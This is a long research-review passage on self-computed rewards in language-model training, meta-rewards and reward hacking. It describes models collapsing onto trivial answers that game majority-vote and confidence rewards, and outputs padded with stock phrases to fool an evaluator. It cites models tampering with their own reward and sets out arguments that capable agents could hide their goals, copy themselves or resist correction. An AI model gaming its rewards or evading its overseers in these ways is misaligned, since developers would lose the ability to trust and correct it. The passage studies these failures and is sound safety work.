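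$$r_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common answer among } a_1,\dots,a_N\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A confidence reward doesn't need a final answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One confidence reward is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. If each token had a probability of 0.9, the reward is −0.11, and if each had a probability of 0.5, it is −0.69. Another method is to ask the model whether its solution is correct and reward it according to the probability it gives to "Yes".

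None of these methods lets the model choose its reward function. But the reward is calculated from a vote among the model's own answers or from its own probabilities, so the model can raise it without solving any problems, much as the corridor robot could with a photograph in front of its camera. SIMA 2 and Reward Engine leave somewhat less room for this, because the acting model can't alter whatever scores it.

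Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model rewarded by majority voting could trivially maximise its reward by answering 0 to every maths problem. All its solutions would agree, so each would earn 1. None would score above the group's average, so training would provide no signal to change the model, just as a constant reward gives an agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

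### What these rewards favour

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why majority voting drives a model towards the answer it already gives most often. Let p be the probability of that answer. Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best model by this measure multiplies the probability of every solution that ends in the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

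$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

Suppose β is 1, a wrong answer has a probability of 40%, and the correct answer has a probability of 35%. One round raises the wrong answer to 64% and lowers the correct one to 21%. After five rounds, they are at 99% and 0.6%. If the correct answer had started with the higher probability, it would have come to dominate in the same way.

In the limit, the model gives only its initial majority answer. The proof assumes that the same answer keeps winning the vote and that its probability rises with every update. Real training takes only a partial step each round, so the probability rises more slowly. For convergence, these steps also must not shrink too fast, or the probability could level off below 1.

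*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter argument about confidence. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible next tokens, and the reward for picking a token is the logarithm of its probability. The rewards are then −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. Picking tokens in proportion to their probabilities gives an average reward of −1.03, while always picking the most likely token gives −0.69. No mixture can do better, because an average can't exceed its largest term.

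Wang and colleagues call the result *triviality bias*. In a maths solution, the most likely token may well be the right one, but in a story it tends to be part of a stock phrase. The argument covers one token at a time, with the confidence scores held fixed. Over a whole text, a model might get even more reward by writing an unlikely token that makes everything after it easy to predict, such as the start of a phrase that it then repeats.

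### Early gains

Training a model towards its most likely answer helps if the model is usually right. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on maths problems without using the answers, then tested them on 500 competition problems. Training with majority voting raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B from 63.6% to 67.8%, while the best of four methods that used the answers reached 67.6%. A model of similar size from Meta's Llama family improved from 47.0% to 51.0%, compared with 51.8% for the best method that used the answers.

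Zhang and colleagues wanted a reward that was harder to exploit, so theirs also checks the intermediate steps of each solution. It favours solutions whose steps point to their own final answer early and consistently, and adds a bonus for less predictable reasoning. With this reward, the two models scored 68.2% and 51.2%, slightly more than with majority voting. But reasoning that pointed to 0 from its first line would get the highest score for consistency, so the extra test doesn't rule out the trivial solution.

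Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used the question "Is the answer correct?" to train Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school word problems. The reward was the log probability the model gave to "Yes". The model's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and closely followed that of a model trained with the true answers.

Gains this large don't necessarily mean the model learned new mathematics. He et al. cite earlier work that attributes early gains to learning the expected answer format.

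### Collapse in longer training

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared rewards based on true answers, majority voting and confidence in several Qwen and Llama models. Each training set had 1,024 problems that the model being trained could solve at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts. Majority voting used 16 solutions per problem.

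Majority voting gave lasting improvement only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had previously been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. A Llama model got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. The confidence reward led to collapse in every setting, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 200 steps.

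By step 846, Qwen2.5-3B was answering 0 to unrelated science questions, including one about a sugar solution and another about a moment of inertia. In both cases its written reasoning reached the correct result (68.4 grams for the sugar question), but it then gave 0 as the final answer. It still earned the full reward, because the reward depended on its solutions agreeing with each other, and they all gave 0.

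He and colleagues tested whether better engineering could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, using five rewards computed from the model's own output. At first, majority voting matched or beat training with true answers on three sets of competition problems. Then accuracy fell while agreement among the solutions kept rising.

Researchers varied how randomly the model chose its tokens, how much data went into each update, how strongly training penalized departures from the original model, and how many solutions the model wrote per problem. Training eventually made the model worse under nearly every setting. The most stable combination delayed collapse until about step 1,000, after roughly four passes through the data.

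The way each model failed depended on what its formula measured:

| Reward | What raises it | How the model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement among final answers | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Predictions that are far from uniform | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole text | Likely tokens, and fewer of them | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Text became repetitive |
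| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Text became repetitive |

If a language model's reward is the probability it assigns to its own text, it can get a higher reward by leaving out its reasoning, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, while fifty give 0.005. Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short text, but the model can then raise its reward by adding repetitive text that is easy to predict.

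The timing of collapse depended heavily on the starting model. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. For a related Qwen model that had first been trained on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, over 80% of rewards were still correct at the end of the run.

Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues therefore propose the step at which a model collapses as a low-compute test of how well it will respond to reinforcement learning. They say the test needs no true answers, but finding that step requires at least some, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that the true answers would give.

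In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model surer of its initial answer, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This fits the theory, which also considers one problem at a time.

But training on one problem can affect another. He and colleagues picked six problems on which the highest-scoring solution was usually wrong, and trained the model on each separately. It then solved two other problems it had got wrong before. The theory for a single problem can't explain this.

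### When wrong votes do little harm

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* how such transfer can occur. Each training update combines the effects of many problems. A problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong label matters mainly if other wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

Suppose each of 256 problems moves the model 0.15 units in a shared, useful direction, and 76 of them have wrong labels that each add a push of length 1. The useful pushes add up to about 38 units. If the wrong labels push in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and their sum has a length of about √76, or 9. If they all push in the same direction, they add up to 76 units, about twice the useful total.

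Wilson and colleagues measured these effects by computing how each solution would change the model. For five Qwen and Llama models, they estimated the direction of the average update under majority voting and compared it with the direction under true answers. The estimated cosines between the two ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. A cosine of 1 means identical directions, and sampling error can push an estimate above 1. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 of 256 problems, but they estimated that the combined update still improved the expected true score on 82% of those 76.

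They also corrupted true labels, either at random or by a shared rule that marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Solutions with a wrong reward | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, some changed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, some changed by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
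| True labels, more changed by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty | Not applicable | 0.902 |

The same number of errors can therefore be almost harmless or ruinous, depending on whether they have something in common. Votes on other problems can outweigh scattered mistakes, but this protection disappears once a single habit, such as answering 0 to everything, starts winning votes across many problems.

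Wilson and colleagues didn't observe that change. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates, or about 5,000 problems, whereas collapse under He and colleagues' most stable settings came after about 68,000 problems. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems. After the 20 updates, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training with majority voting can therefore correct some wrong answers on other problems, at least early on.

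Training with true answers still worked better than training with majority votes. With 64 votes per problem, the starting model correctly answered 74.7% of a set of 500 competition problems. Training with majority votes raised this to 77.2%, and training with true answers raised it to 84.5%. The errors from successive updates also built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Similar update directions at each step therefore don't guarantee similar results, and these measurements can't show that longer training would be safe.

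Results from small training sets are harder to explain. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model trains repeatedly on the same problems, because its errors can accumulate. He and colleagues, however, found that training on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse over 600 updates, while training on 512 or more did. Even training on 32 problems chosen because their majority answers were mostly wrong improved performance on other problems. They attribute this to the model memorising a few answers without changing much elsewhere. It may also help that once the solutions to each of those problems agree, majority voting gives them all the same reward, so the updates shrink to almost nothing.

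### Correcting the confidence reward

Wang and colleagues tried to make a confidence reward useful for writing, where there is no answer key. They start with a general model and train a copy on good examples of writing, which makes it a specialist. If the specialist gives a token probability p and the general model gives it q, the corrected reward is

$$r=\ln p+k\,(1-p)^{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

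The constants k and λ control the strength and shape of the correction. The added term rewards tokens that are more probable under the specialist than under the general model, but it shrinks as p approaches 1.

Suppose k and λ are both 1. A stock word with p = 0.9 and q = 0.88 gets about −0.10 with or without the correction. A more distinctive word with p = 0.3 and q = 0.05 gets −1.20 without the correction and 0.05 with it, so the correction makes it score higher than the stock word.

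On LongBench-Write, a test of long-form writing, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially scored 74.7. Training on the writing examples raised this to 83.1. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.5 with the plain confidence reward and 86.3 with the corrected reward. The difference between the two rewards was larger for DeepWriter-8B, which already specialised in writing. Its score for literature and arts fell from 70.6 to 69.6 with the plain reward but rose to 74.2 with the corrected one. Other companies' language models scored the writing.

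The correction also helped in mathematics. A Qwen maths model's average score on six tests rose from 44.1 after training on worked solutions to 48.9 with plain confidence and 50.2 with the correction. Wang and colleagues report that the model lost variety more slowly with the correction, but it could still collapse eventually.

Wang and colleagues describe the method as working without external supervision, but the examples that trained the specialist came from outside and account for most of the improvement on LongBench-Write. During reinforcement learning, they also add a reference text to each group of the model's outputs. A reference that scores well raises the group's average, which makes it harder for a trivial text to score above that average. The correction therefore makes better use of outside information but still needs it.

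### How much outside information is enough

Rentschler and Roberts kept training their model long after its accuracy had levelled off. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy eventually fell sharply. Its solutions had become formulaic, with phrases that repeated the final answer or presented it as the only logical conclusion. These phrases made the evaluator more likely to output "Yes" for a wrong solution.

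A separate evaluator with fixed parameters didn't reliably prevent this. With two of the frozen evaluators, accuracy peaked and then declined. The model in training couldn't change these evaluators, but it could still learn to write what they accepted. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother, but the collapse still happened because the model in training found formulas that most of them accepted.

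It did help to show the evaluator the correct numerical answers to a small share of the problems before it judged their solutions. It judged the rest as before. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw answers for 10% of the problems, and slipped only slightly at 1%.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these few cases anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help, because it heavily penalizes wrong solutions that are exposed, even if exposure is rare. Suppose a correct solution gets "Yes" with a probability of 95%, and a wrong one padded with stock phrases gets 99%. The padded solution's reward is 0.04 higher. If the true answer lowers its probability of "Yes" to 0.1%, its reward falls from −0.01 to −6.9. At one check per hundred problems, this lowers its average reward by 0.07, which is more than the padding gains. If the reward were the probability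 itself, the same checks would lower the average by only 0.01, and the padded solution would still get the higher reward.

The true answer appears only in the evaluator's prompt, so the model can't tell from the problem whether it will be checked. If it could, it might solve the checked problems honestly and use stock phrases on the rest.

Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that outside labels don't have to be very accurate. They replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answers, then kept the labels fixed during training. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models got worse once half were wrong. On the correctly labeled problems, the model still had to give the right answer to earn the reward, and it couldn't make any of the labels easier to match by changing its answers.

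Keeping the labels fixed is not enough, though. Wilson and colleagues tried labels from a frozen copy of the starting model. These were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model, but the resulting updates contained much less of what the model would have learned from true answers. A fixed standard made by the model may keep the model from drifting, but the model can also learn less from it than from a standard that changes as the model does.

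Outside information can also come before reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama model further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 problems with correct, fully written-out reasoning. Rewarding the model by majority vote, which had previously failed, then improved it. Training on final solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect.

A model can check its own work much more reliably on some tasks. He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution takes only arithmetic, which is easier than searching for one. The model judged its own solutions, and its verdicts served as the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, then recovered, while the true score kept rising. The smaller base model, however, succeeded with only one of the two checking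 prompts.

A self-computed reward can therefore work without outside help in short training runs, but none of these experiments shows that it stays reliable indefinitely on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Researchers can stop training before a collapse, but they need an independent test to know when accuracy has peaked. Most of the models also had eight billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones might train longer before collapsing or find better ways to exploit the reward.

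The 1% result is encouraging because it suggests that people may not need to label most of the data. But it comes from one model on word problems with a single numerical answer. An essay or a research plan may have no such answer to show the evaluator, so whoever labelled the 1% would have to use their judgement instead.

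## What a fixed meta-reward does not secure

Some tasks have a clear outside standard. For example, a program can check whether a simulated agent has reached its goal, and the agent can't alter the check. But a reward function that scores well by such a standard can still fail when the agent encounters something that was missing from the search.

### A shortcut that the search never saw

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for useful reward functions in small grid worlds. In one task, DoorKey-8x8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. A second task, UnlockPickup, also involves a key and a locked door.

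The candidates resemble Keramati and Gutkin's model of hunger. Each has four needs, which the agent relieves by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or opening or closing something. A need $h_k$ starts every episode at 0.5, may grow at each step, and falls when the matching event happens. The reward is the fall in a weighted total:

$$V(h)=\sum_k w_k h_k^{2}, \qquad r_t = V(h_t)-V(h_{t+1})$$

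Each of the four needs has a weight, a growth rate and an amount of relief, so twelve numbers define a candidate reward. The agent learns from both this reward and the task's own reward.

The upper-level score was the agent's average success rate over all of training on the two tasks. Metoyer scored 120 random candidates and 120 from CMA-ES, a search method that concentrates on the regions where earlier candidates did well. Metoyer then put the best three from each search through fresh runs and took the winner of each group to the final tests. The whole search took 1,560 training runs. Metoyer published the protocol, including the planned statistical tests, before any search results existed.

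The final tests added KeyCorridorS3R2, a task the search had never used, which has several closed doors. The table shows the average success rate over training, with 20 runs per entry.

| Reward | DoorKey-8x8 | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridorS3R2 (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Task reward and a bonus for new views | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Winner of the random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
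| Winner of the CMA-ES search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Needs designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

Both searches found rewards that helped on all three tasks. On the new task, the CMA-ES winner beat the other searched reward and both simpler ones in the planned tests. The hand-designed reward did better still, but its designer had specified that picking up a key and opening the locked door mattered on that task. The searched reward gives a bonus for the first door of any kind, so the agent may use up that bonus before it reaches the locked one. Metoyer suggests this explanation but has not tested it.

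Metoyer then retrained agents with the CMA-ES winner on DoorKey-8x8, but changed an action that normally does nothing so that it set all their needs to zero without penalty. Average success fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time by the end. All 20 runs met that standard without the reset, but only 4 of 20 did with it. Agents with the reset also did worse than agents with no added reward, which averaged 0.286, though that comparison was not one of the planned tests.

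The formula may partly explain this. Picking up the key normally gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.5², or about 0.16. After a reset, it gives none for the rest of the episode, because the need for pickups never recovers under this formula. The reward for opening the door disappears in the same way. An untrained agent choosing at random among seven actions resets its needs about once every seven steps, so it will usually have lost both rewards before it reaches the key. That would remove the guidance the added reward was meant to provide, but it doesn't explain why the agents did worse than with no added reward.

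### A limit on the reward did not protect it

The search didn't create this weakness. In an earlier study, Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, had found it in a hand-designed reward with three needs. That reward had seemed safe because an agent can collect only a limited amount of it. Let $D_t$ be the drive at step $t$, the sum of the squared needs. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the undiscounted rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end:

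$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\dots+(D_{T-1}-D_T) = D_0-D_T \le 0.75$$

The drive starts at 0.75 and is never negative, so the total can't exceed 0.75, with or without discounting, however often the agent resets its needs. The task's own reward comes only with success, so an agent that fails the task can't earn more than 0.75. Metoyer sampled 200 layouts of DoorKey-8x8 and found, for each, a way to use the reset once or twice, solve the task and earn at least 1.46. The best policy under this reward therefore uses the reset briefly and then solves the task.

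The agents didn't learn that policy. Only 2 of 80 runs solved DoorKey-8x8 with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a related task, none of the 20 runs succeeded with the reset, and all 20 succeeded without it. The agents picked up the key in at least 73% of episodes but opened the door in 17% or fewer.

They hadn't learned to favor the reset either. Their choices stayed close to random throughout training, and by the end they used the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with the 14% expected by chance. The argument about trivial goals concerned a chooser that prefers an easy reward because it yields more. In this experiment the easy option yielded less, but its presence was enough to stop a standard learning method from finding the better one.

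A price on the shortcut solved the problem. Metoyer charged the agents for each reset and counted how many of 20 runs solved the task:

| Cost per reset | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that a cost of 0.1 would be too low. In all, 9 of the study's 23 hypotheses were wrong, which is a reason to be careful about predicting how a reward will fail.

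The best defense of a fixed meta-reward is that the standard was correct. Under it, the searched reward scores 0.136 in the world with the reset. A search in that world could have done better by setting all the weights to zero, which leaves only the task's own reward. Metoyer therefore recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search environments. Nobody knows yet whether such a search would find a reward that resists exploitation through the reset and still helps the agent learn.

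This remedy covers only the shortcuts that a designer thinks of. To catch the others, someone would have to keep scoring the agent against the standard after the search ended, and replace the reward when the score dropped. In a grid world, a few episodes would fail before the reward was replaced, but this is a poor safeguard where one failure does lasting damage.

A fixed meta-reward is also hard to measure accurately. Metoyer's first scores came from three runs per task, and a search that picks the highest score partly selects for luck. The CMA-ES winner's score dropped from 0.692 to 0.596 on retesting.

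### When the standard rewards means as ends

A designer also has to decide what the fixed meta-reward should measure. If that choice is wrong, protecting the meta-reward from change only preserves the mistake. One such mistake is rewarding something that people value only for what it leads to.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), an AI assistant watches Alice pick vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that learns to serve more vegetables has misunderstood her, because she would rather it found a healthier ice cream.

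Marklund and colleagues show that an agent making that mistake can do as badly as possible, even though it values the same steps as a person. Their example has three states, which can be called waiting, the means and the end. Waiting gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave moves to the means with probability ε at each step. The means gives a reward of −1 per step. From there the agent can stay put or move on to the end, which gives a reward of $M$ and sends it back to waiting.

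Suppose ε is 1/100 and $M$ is 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose a designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under this faulty reward, a full round earns 101, or 0.99 per step, while staying at the means earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the faulty reward stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst any policy can get.

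To measure the confusion, Marklund and colleagues mix the true reward $r$ with the value function $V_{*}$, which is high for states that lead to reward later:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r+\beta\,V_{*}$$

Here β is the degree of confusion, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. In the example with 100 steps of waiting, the agent gets stuck once β is slightly over 2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small β is, there are values of $M$ and ε for which the agent gets stuck.

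People's choices can easily produce such a mixture. Researchers commonly show someone two short stretches of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. This method assumes that people add up only the rewards within each stretch. But someone who sees an agent reach a means to an end will probably also count what it makes possible. If people do this and each stretch is a single step, the fitted function is the value function, up to a constant. With longer stretches, it is a mixture of reward and value.

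The theorem about getting stuck covers only this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't reach the end often but can stay at the means indefinitely, even though it loses by staying. They also say that reward functions learned in practice are unlikely to fit their formula exactly.

A two-level design can correct this confusion of means with ends, as long as it stays at the lower level. The corridor robot's bonus for new cells rewarded a means, and the upper-level score revealed which version rewarded it too much. If the standard counts only ends, an agent stuck at the means will score −1 per step, and a search will reject the reward that caused this. A designer can therefore reward useful steps freely in the reward function and keep them out of the standard.

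It is harder to keep means separate from ends when the standard comes from human judgement. A caregiver who praises a robot for moving a boulder, when the point was to let someone pass, has rewarded the means instead of the end. Silver and Sutton propose judging results instead. For example, a person would report how a cake tasted, rather than an expert assessing the recipe beforehand. They argue that judging in advance also limits an agent, because the agent can't discover a good strategy that the expert underrates.

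Measuring results removes the expert's guess, but doesn't guarantee that the result is an end in itself. Silver and Sutton suggest exam results as the reward for an assistant that teaches Spanish. For someone who wants to talk to their in-laws, a high mark is only a means to that.

### Agents that don't pursue the reward that trained them

Even if the standard is right and the search covers every situation that matters, the trained agent may still pursue a different goal.

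Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimizers, by which he means agents that reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, such an agent would rather have the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever the AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led up to it, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Later the AI learns what the button does and considers pressing it. It decides not to, because its training hasn't strengthened a habit of seeking button presses, and because it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a system that presses buttons and puts away less trash.

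One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Another objection comes from theorems showing that certain algorithms end up with a policy that maximizes reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume the agent explores far more than any real agent would. Cocaine would be rewarding to a person who took it, but their brain doesn't force them to cross the world to get it.

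This argument is partly reassuring for a fixed meta-reward. An agent that never came to care about its score has no reason to tamper with the scoring. But it may not care about the purpose behind the score either. Suppose a red sign always hangs above the parcel while the corridor robot is learning. The robot may learn to go to the sign instead of the parcel. If it does, and someone later moves the sign to cell 3, the robot will go there. The unchanged meta-reward will give it a low score but won't prevent the mistake.

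In a note he added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust the policy directly, without a model of the world. It may not hold for an agent that plans with such a model. He also accepts that an agent that pressed the button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

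Metoyer's experiments used one of the methods Turner had in mind and left the button within the agents' reach from the start. The agents failed to solve the task, even though solving it would have earned them about twice as much reward, so they hadn't become reward optimizers. An agent that isn't seeking reward can still fail because of how reward shapes its habits.

Critics of the essay make the stronger objection that, wherever reward doesn't match the task, a capable agent that works out what will be rewarded earns more reward than one that simply tries to do the task, so training should gradually favour it. Turner's argument works best when reward matches the task throughout training, but real reward functions are rarely that accurate.

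A further difficulty is that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Turner's essay did not cover such models, and he has since said that he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. The evidence so far is limited. Metoyer cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models trained on tasks they could game went on to tamper with their own reward, but only in a tiny fraction of trials. This doesn't suggest that reward had become their main aim.

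### The dispute over the "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton's proposal for learning from experience is close to a meta-reward in practice. In a footnote, they describe human feedback as a single reward function that forms the agent's overall objective, which the agent maximizes by constructing and pursuing its own intrinsic reward. They expect feedback to reveal and correct any misalignment along the way.

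In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes argues that the plan would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. If the reward for improving a user's fitness depends on their step count, the agent could take their tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If it depends on heart rate and sleep, the agent could force the user to exercise and then drug them to sleep. Adding the user's satisfaction to the score gives the agent a reason to force the user to praise it.

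Feedback can adjust the reward function, but only within the set of functions that the designer made available. Byrnes compares this set to a hundred-dimensional snake pit. If every reward function in the set leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, choosing well among them doesn't help. The optimal reward problem has the same limitation, because its solution is the best reward function in the set even if all of them are bad.

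The correction may also come too late, because in the kind of agent Byrnes describes, reward adjusts the agent's desires only after it has acted. That is soon enough for most mistakes, but not if the agent's plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit the reward function.

Byrnes grants that training an agent, watching what it does, switching it off and changing the reward is a great approach for now, and that developers can do impressive work with it. He expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the intervention, because the agent will then plan around it like any other obstacle, just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. For example, an agent may hide what it wants if it expects its developers to change its goals.

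One reply is that a weak agent can't force anyone to praise it, and trying would earn it bad feedback. It might therefore learn to respect people before it becomes strong enough to do otherwise, and keep that attitude. This could happen, but a weak agent can behave well for more than one reason, and the same feedback would also strengthen a habit of cooperating only when the agent can't get away with anything else.

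A better reply is that future agents may not learn from experience alone. Byrnes accepts that kindness in today's language models is some evidence of how they will behave, because they take most of their tendencies from human writing. His objection concerns agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, so how far it applies depends on how much of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning and how much from human writing.

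A designer might also add better rewards to the set. Most people care about others for their own sake, and Byrnes thinks something in the brain's innate reward function causes this. If researchers understood it, they could try to copy it. He has been working on the problem and says nobody has solved it yet.

Byrnes's argument is about systems that don't exist, and his claim that every available reward is dangerous assumes an agent able to overpower or deceive its users. Silver and Sutton's plan could work much as they describe for weaker systems, but people might no longer be able to change the standard once the agent had become strong.

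### Closed to the agent, open to people

Metoyer's reset and the confusion of means with ends both require someone to intervene. A designer therefore wants a standard that people can change but the agent can't. These requirements conflict when the agent can influence people, because an agent that can persuade the user to rewrite the standard can change it through the user.

Physical protection fits these requirements most easily of the three senses of "cannot modify" described earlier, because people can keep the ability to change the meta-reward themselves. Protection through the agent's own incentives fits less easily, because the agent also has an incentive to resist the designer's changes, unless it is indifferent to correction like the agent Everitt and colleagues describe.

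Another approach, which de Font Reaulx proposes in slides, treats reward signals as evidence of what has basic value rather than as the source of that value. In this model, an unknown quantity θ determines basic value, and the agent aims at the value that θ implies. The target stays fixed while the agent's beliefs about it change. The agent has nothing to gain from a constant signal of 1, because a signal it receives regardless of what it does gives it no information about θ.

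A user's correction then counts as information, so the agent may welcome it. Suppose the corridor robot thinks the designer is equally likely to want it in cell 10 or cell 15. It has 100 steps to spend in one of the two cells, and a user who is right 90% of the time can tell it which. The robot expects 50 useful steps if it guesses and 90 if it asks and gets an immediate answer, so it would be willing to wait up to 44 steps for the answer.

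That willingness depends on doubt. Suppose the robot is already 99% sure that cell 10 is right and the same user tells it to go to cell 15. The probability of cell 15 rises only to

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.9}{0.01\times 0.9+0.99\times 0.1}\approx 0.08$$

so the robot stays in cell 10. If it is right, ignoring the user does no harm. If its confidence comes from a faulty assumption that the designer built in, the user can no longer correct it by speaking to it. A designer could prevent this with a rule that the user's word always settles the matter, but that gives the agent a reason to influence what the user says. Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the answer as what the user would have said if the agent had not interfered, which requires the designer to define interference correctly in advance.

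It is also unclear what would connect θ to the designer's wishes. De Font Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the agent's thinking, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, but leaves open whether anything in the world makes the agent's beliefs about that quantity accurate. An agent could therefore treat its signals as evidence about something other than what the designer wants.

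### Whether capable agents keep fixed goals

All these designs assume that an agent's deepest goal stays the same unless someone changes it. The blogger nostalgebraist questions this in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022). People, the only known example of general intelligence, often change what they want by thinking. But in the usual picture of a powerful AI, all its thinking serves a goal that thinking can never change.

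In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) argues that a general AI may well revise its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. The standard reason for expecting goals to stay fixed is that an agent can't rationally change its final goal, because the change would be bad for the goal it has now. Totschnig argues that this reasoning rests on questionable assumptions about what goals are.

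People even revise the rewards they were born with. Byrnes gives the example of someone with a drinking problem who takes disulfiram, a drug that makes alcohol unpleasant. In effect, they edit their innate reward function to suit what they have learned to value. A robot that changed its designer's standard for the same reason might be acting reasonably by its own values.

One answer to these doubts is Everitt and colleagues' proof that a realistic agent with an optimal policy accepts only changes that serve its original reward function. But the proof assumes an agent that already judges everything by a fixed reward function. It doesn't show that training produces such agents, which is what nostalgebraist doubts. Tětek and colleagues also show that an agent that makes small errors in its choices can drift far from its original goal.

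Turner's answer doesn't depend on optimality. An AI that cares about putting trash away can foresee that a changed version of itself would put away less, so it has a reason to avoid the change whatever form its values take. This argument applies to changes that the agent can foresee and recognise as changes. It applies less clearly to a gradual shift in how the agent understands its goal, which is the kind Totschnig has in mind.

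Some of those shifts may not be changes of goal. A robot that wants to deliver parcels where people need them will go to different cells as it learns more about people, while its standard stays the same. This may not reassure a designer much, because if the robot's idea of what people need drifts far enough, the standard may stop serving its purpose even though its wording hasn't changed.

Unstable goals would not make a capable agent safe, either. To do permanent harm, the agent would have to keep a goal only long enough to carry out one plan, which might take a week.

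If capable agents do revise their goals, a designer can't rely on an agent to protect a standard just because the agent has no incentive to change it. A standard kept outside the agent would survive the revision, and people could still use it to detect that the agent's behaviour had changed. Someone would then have to notice the falling score and still be able to act on it.
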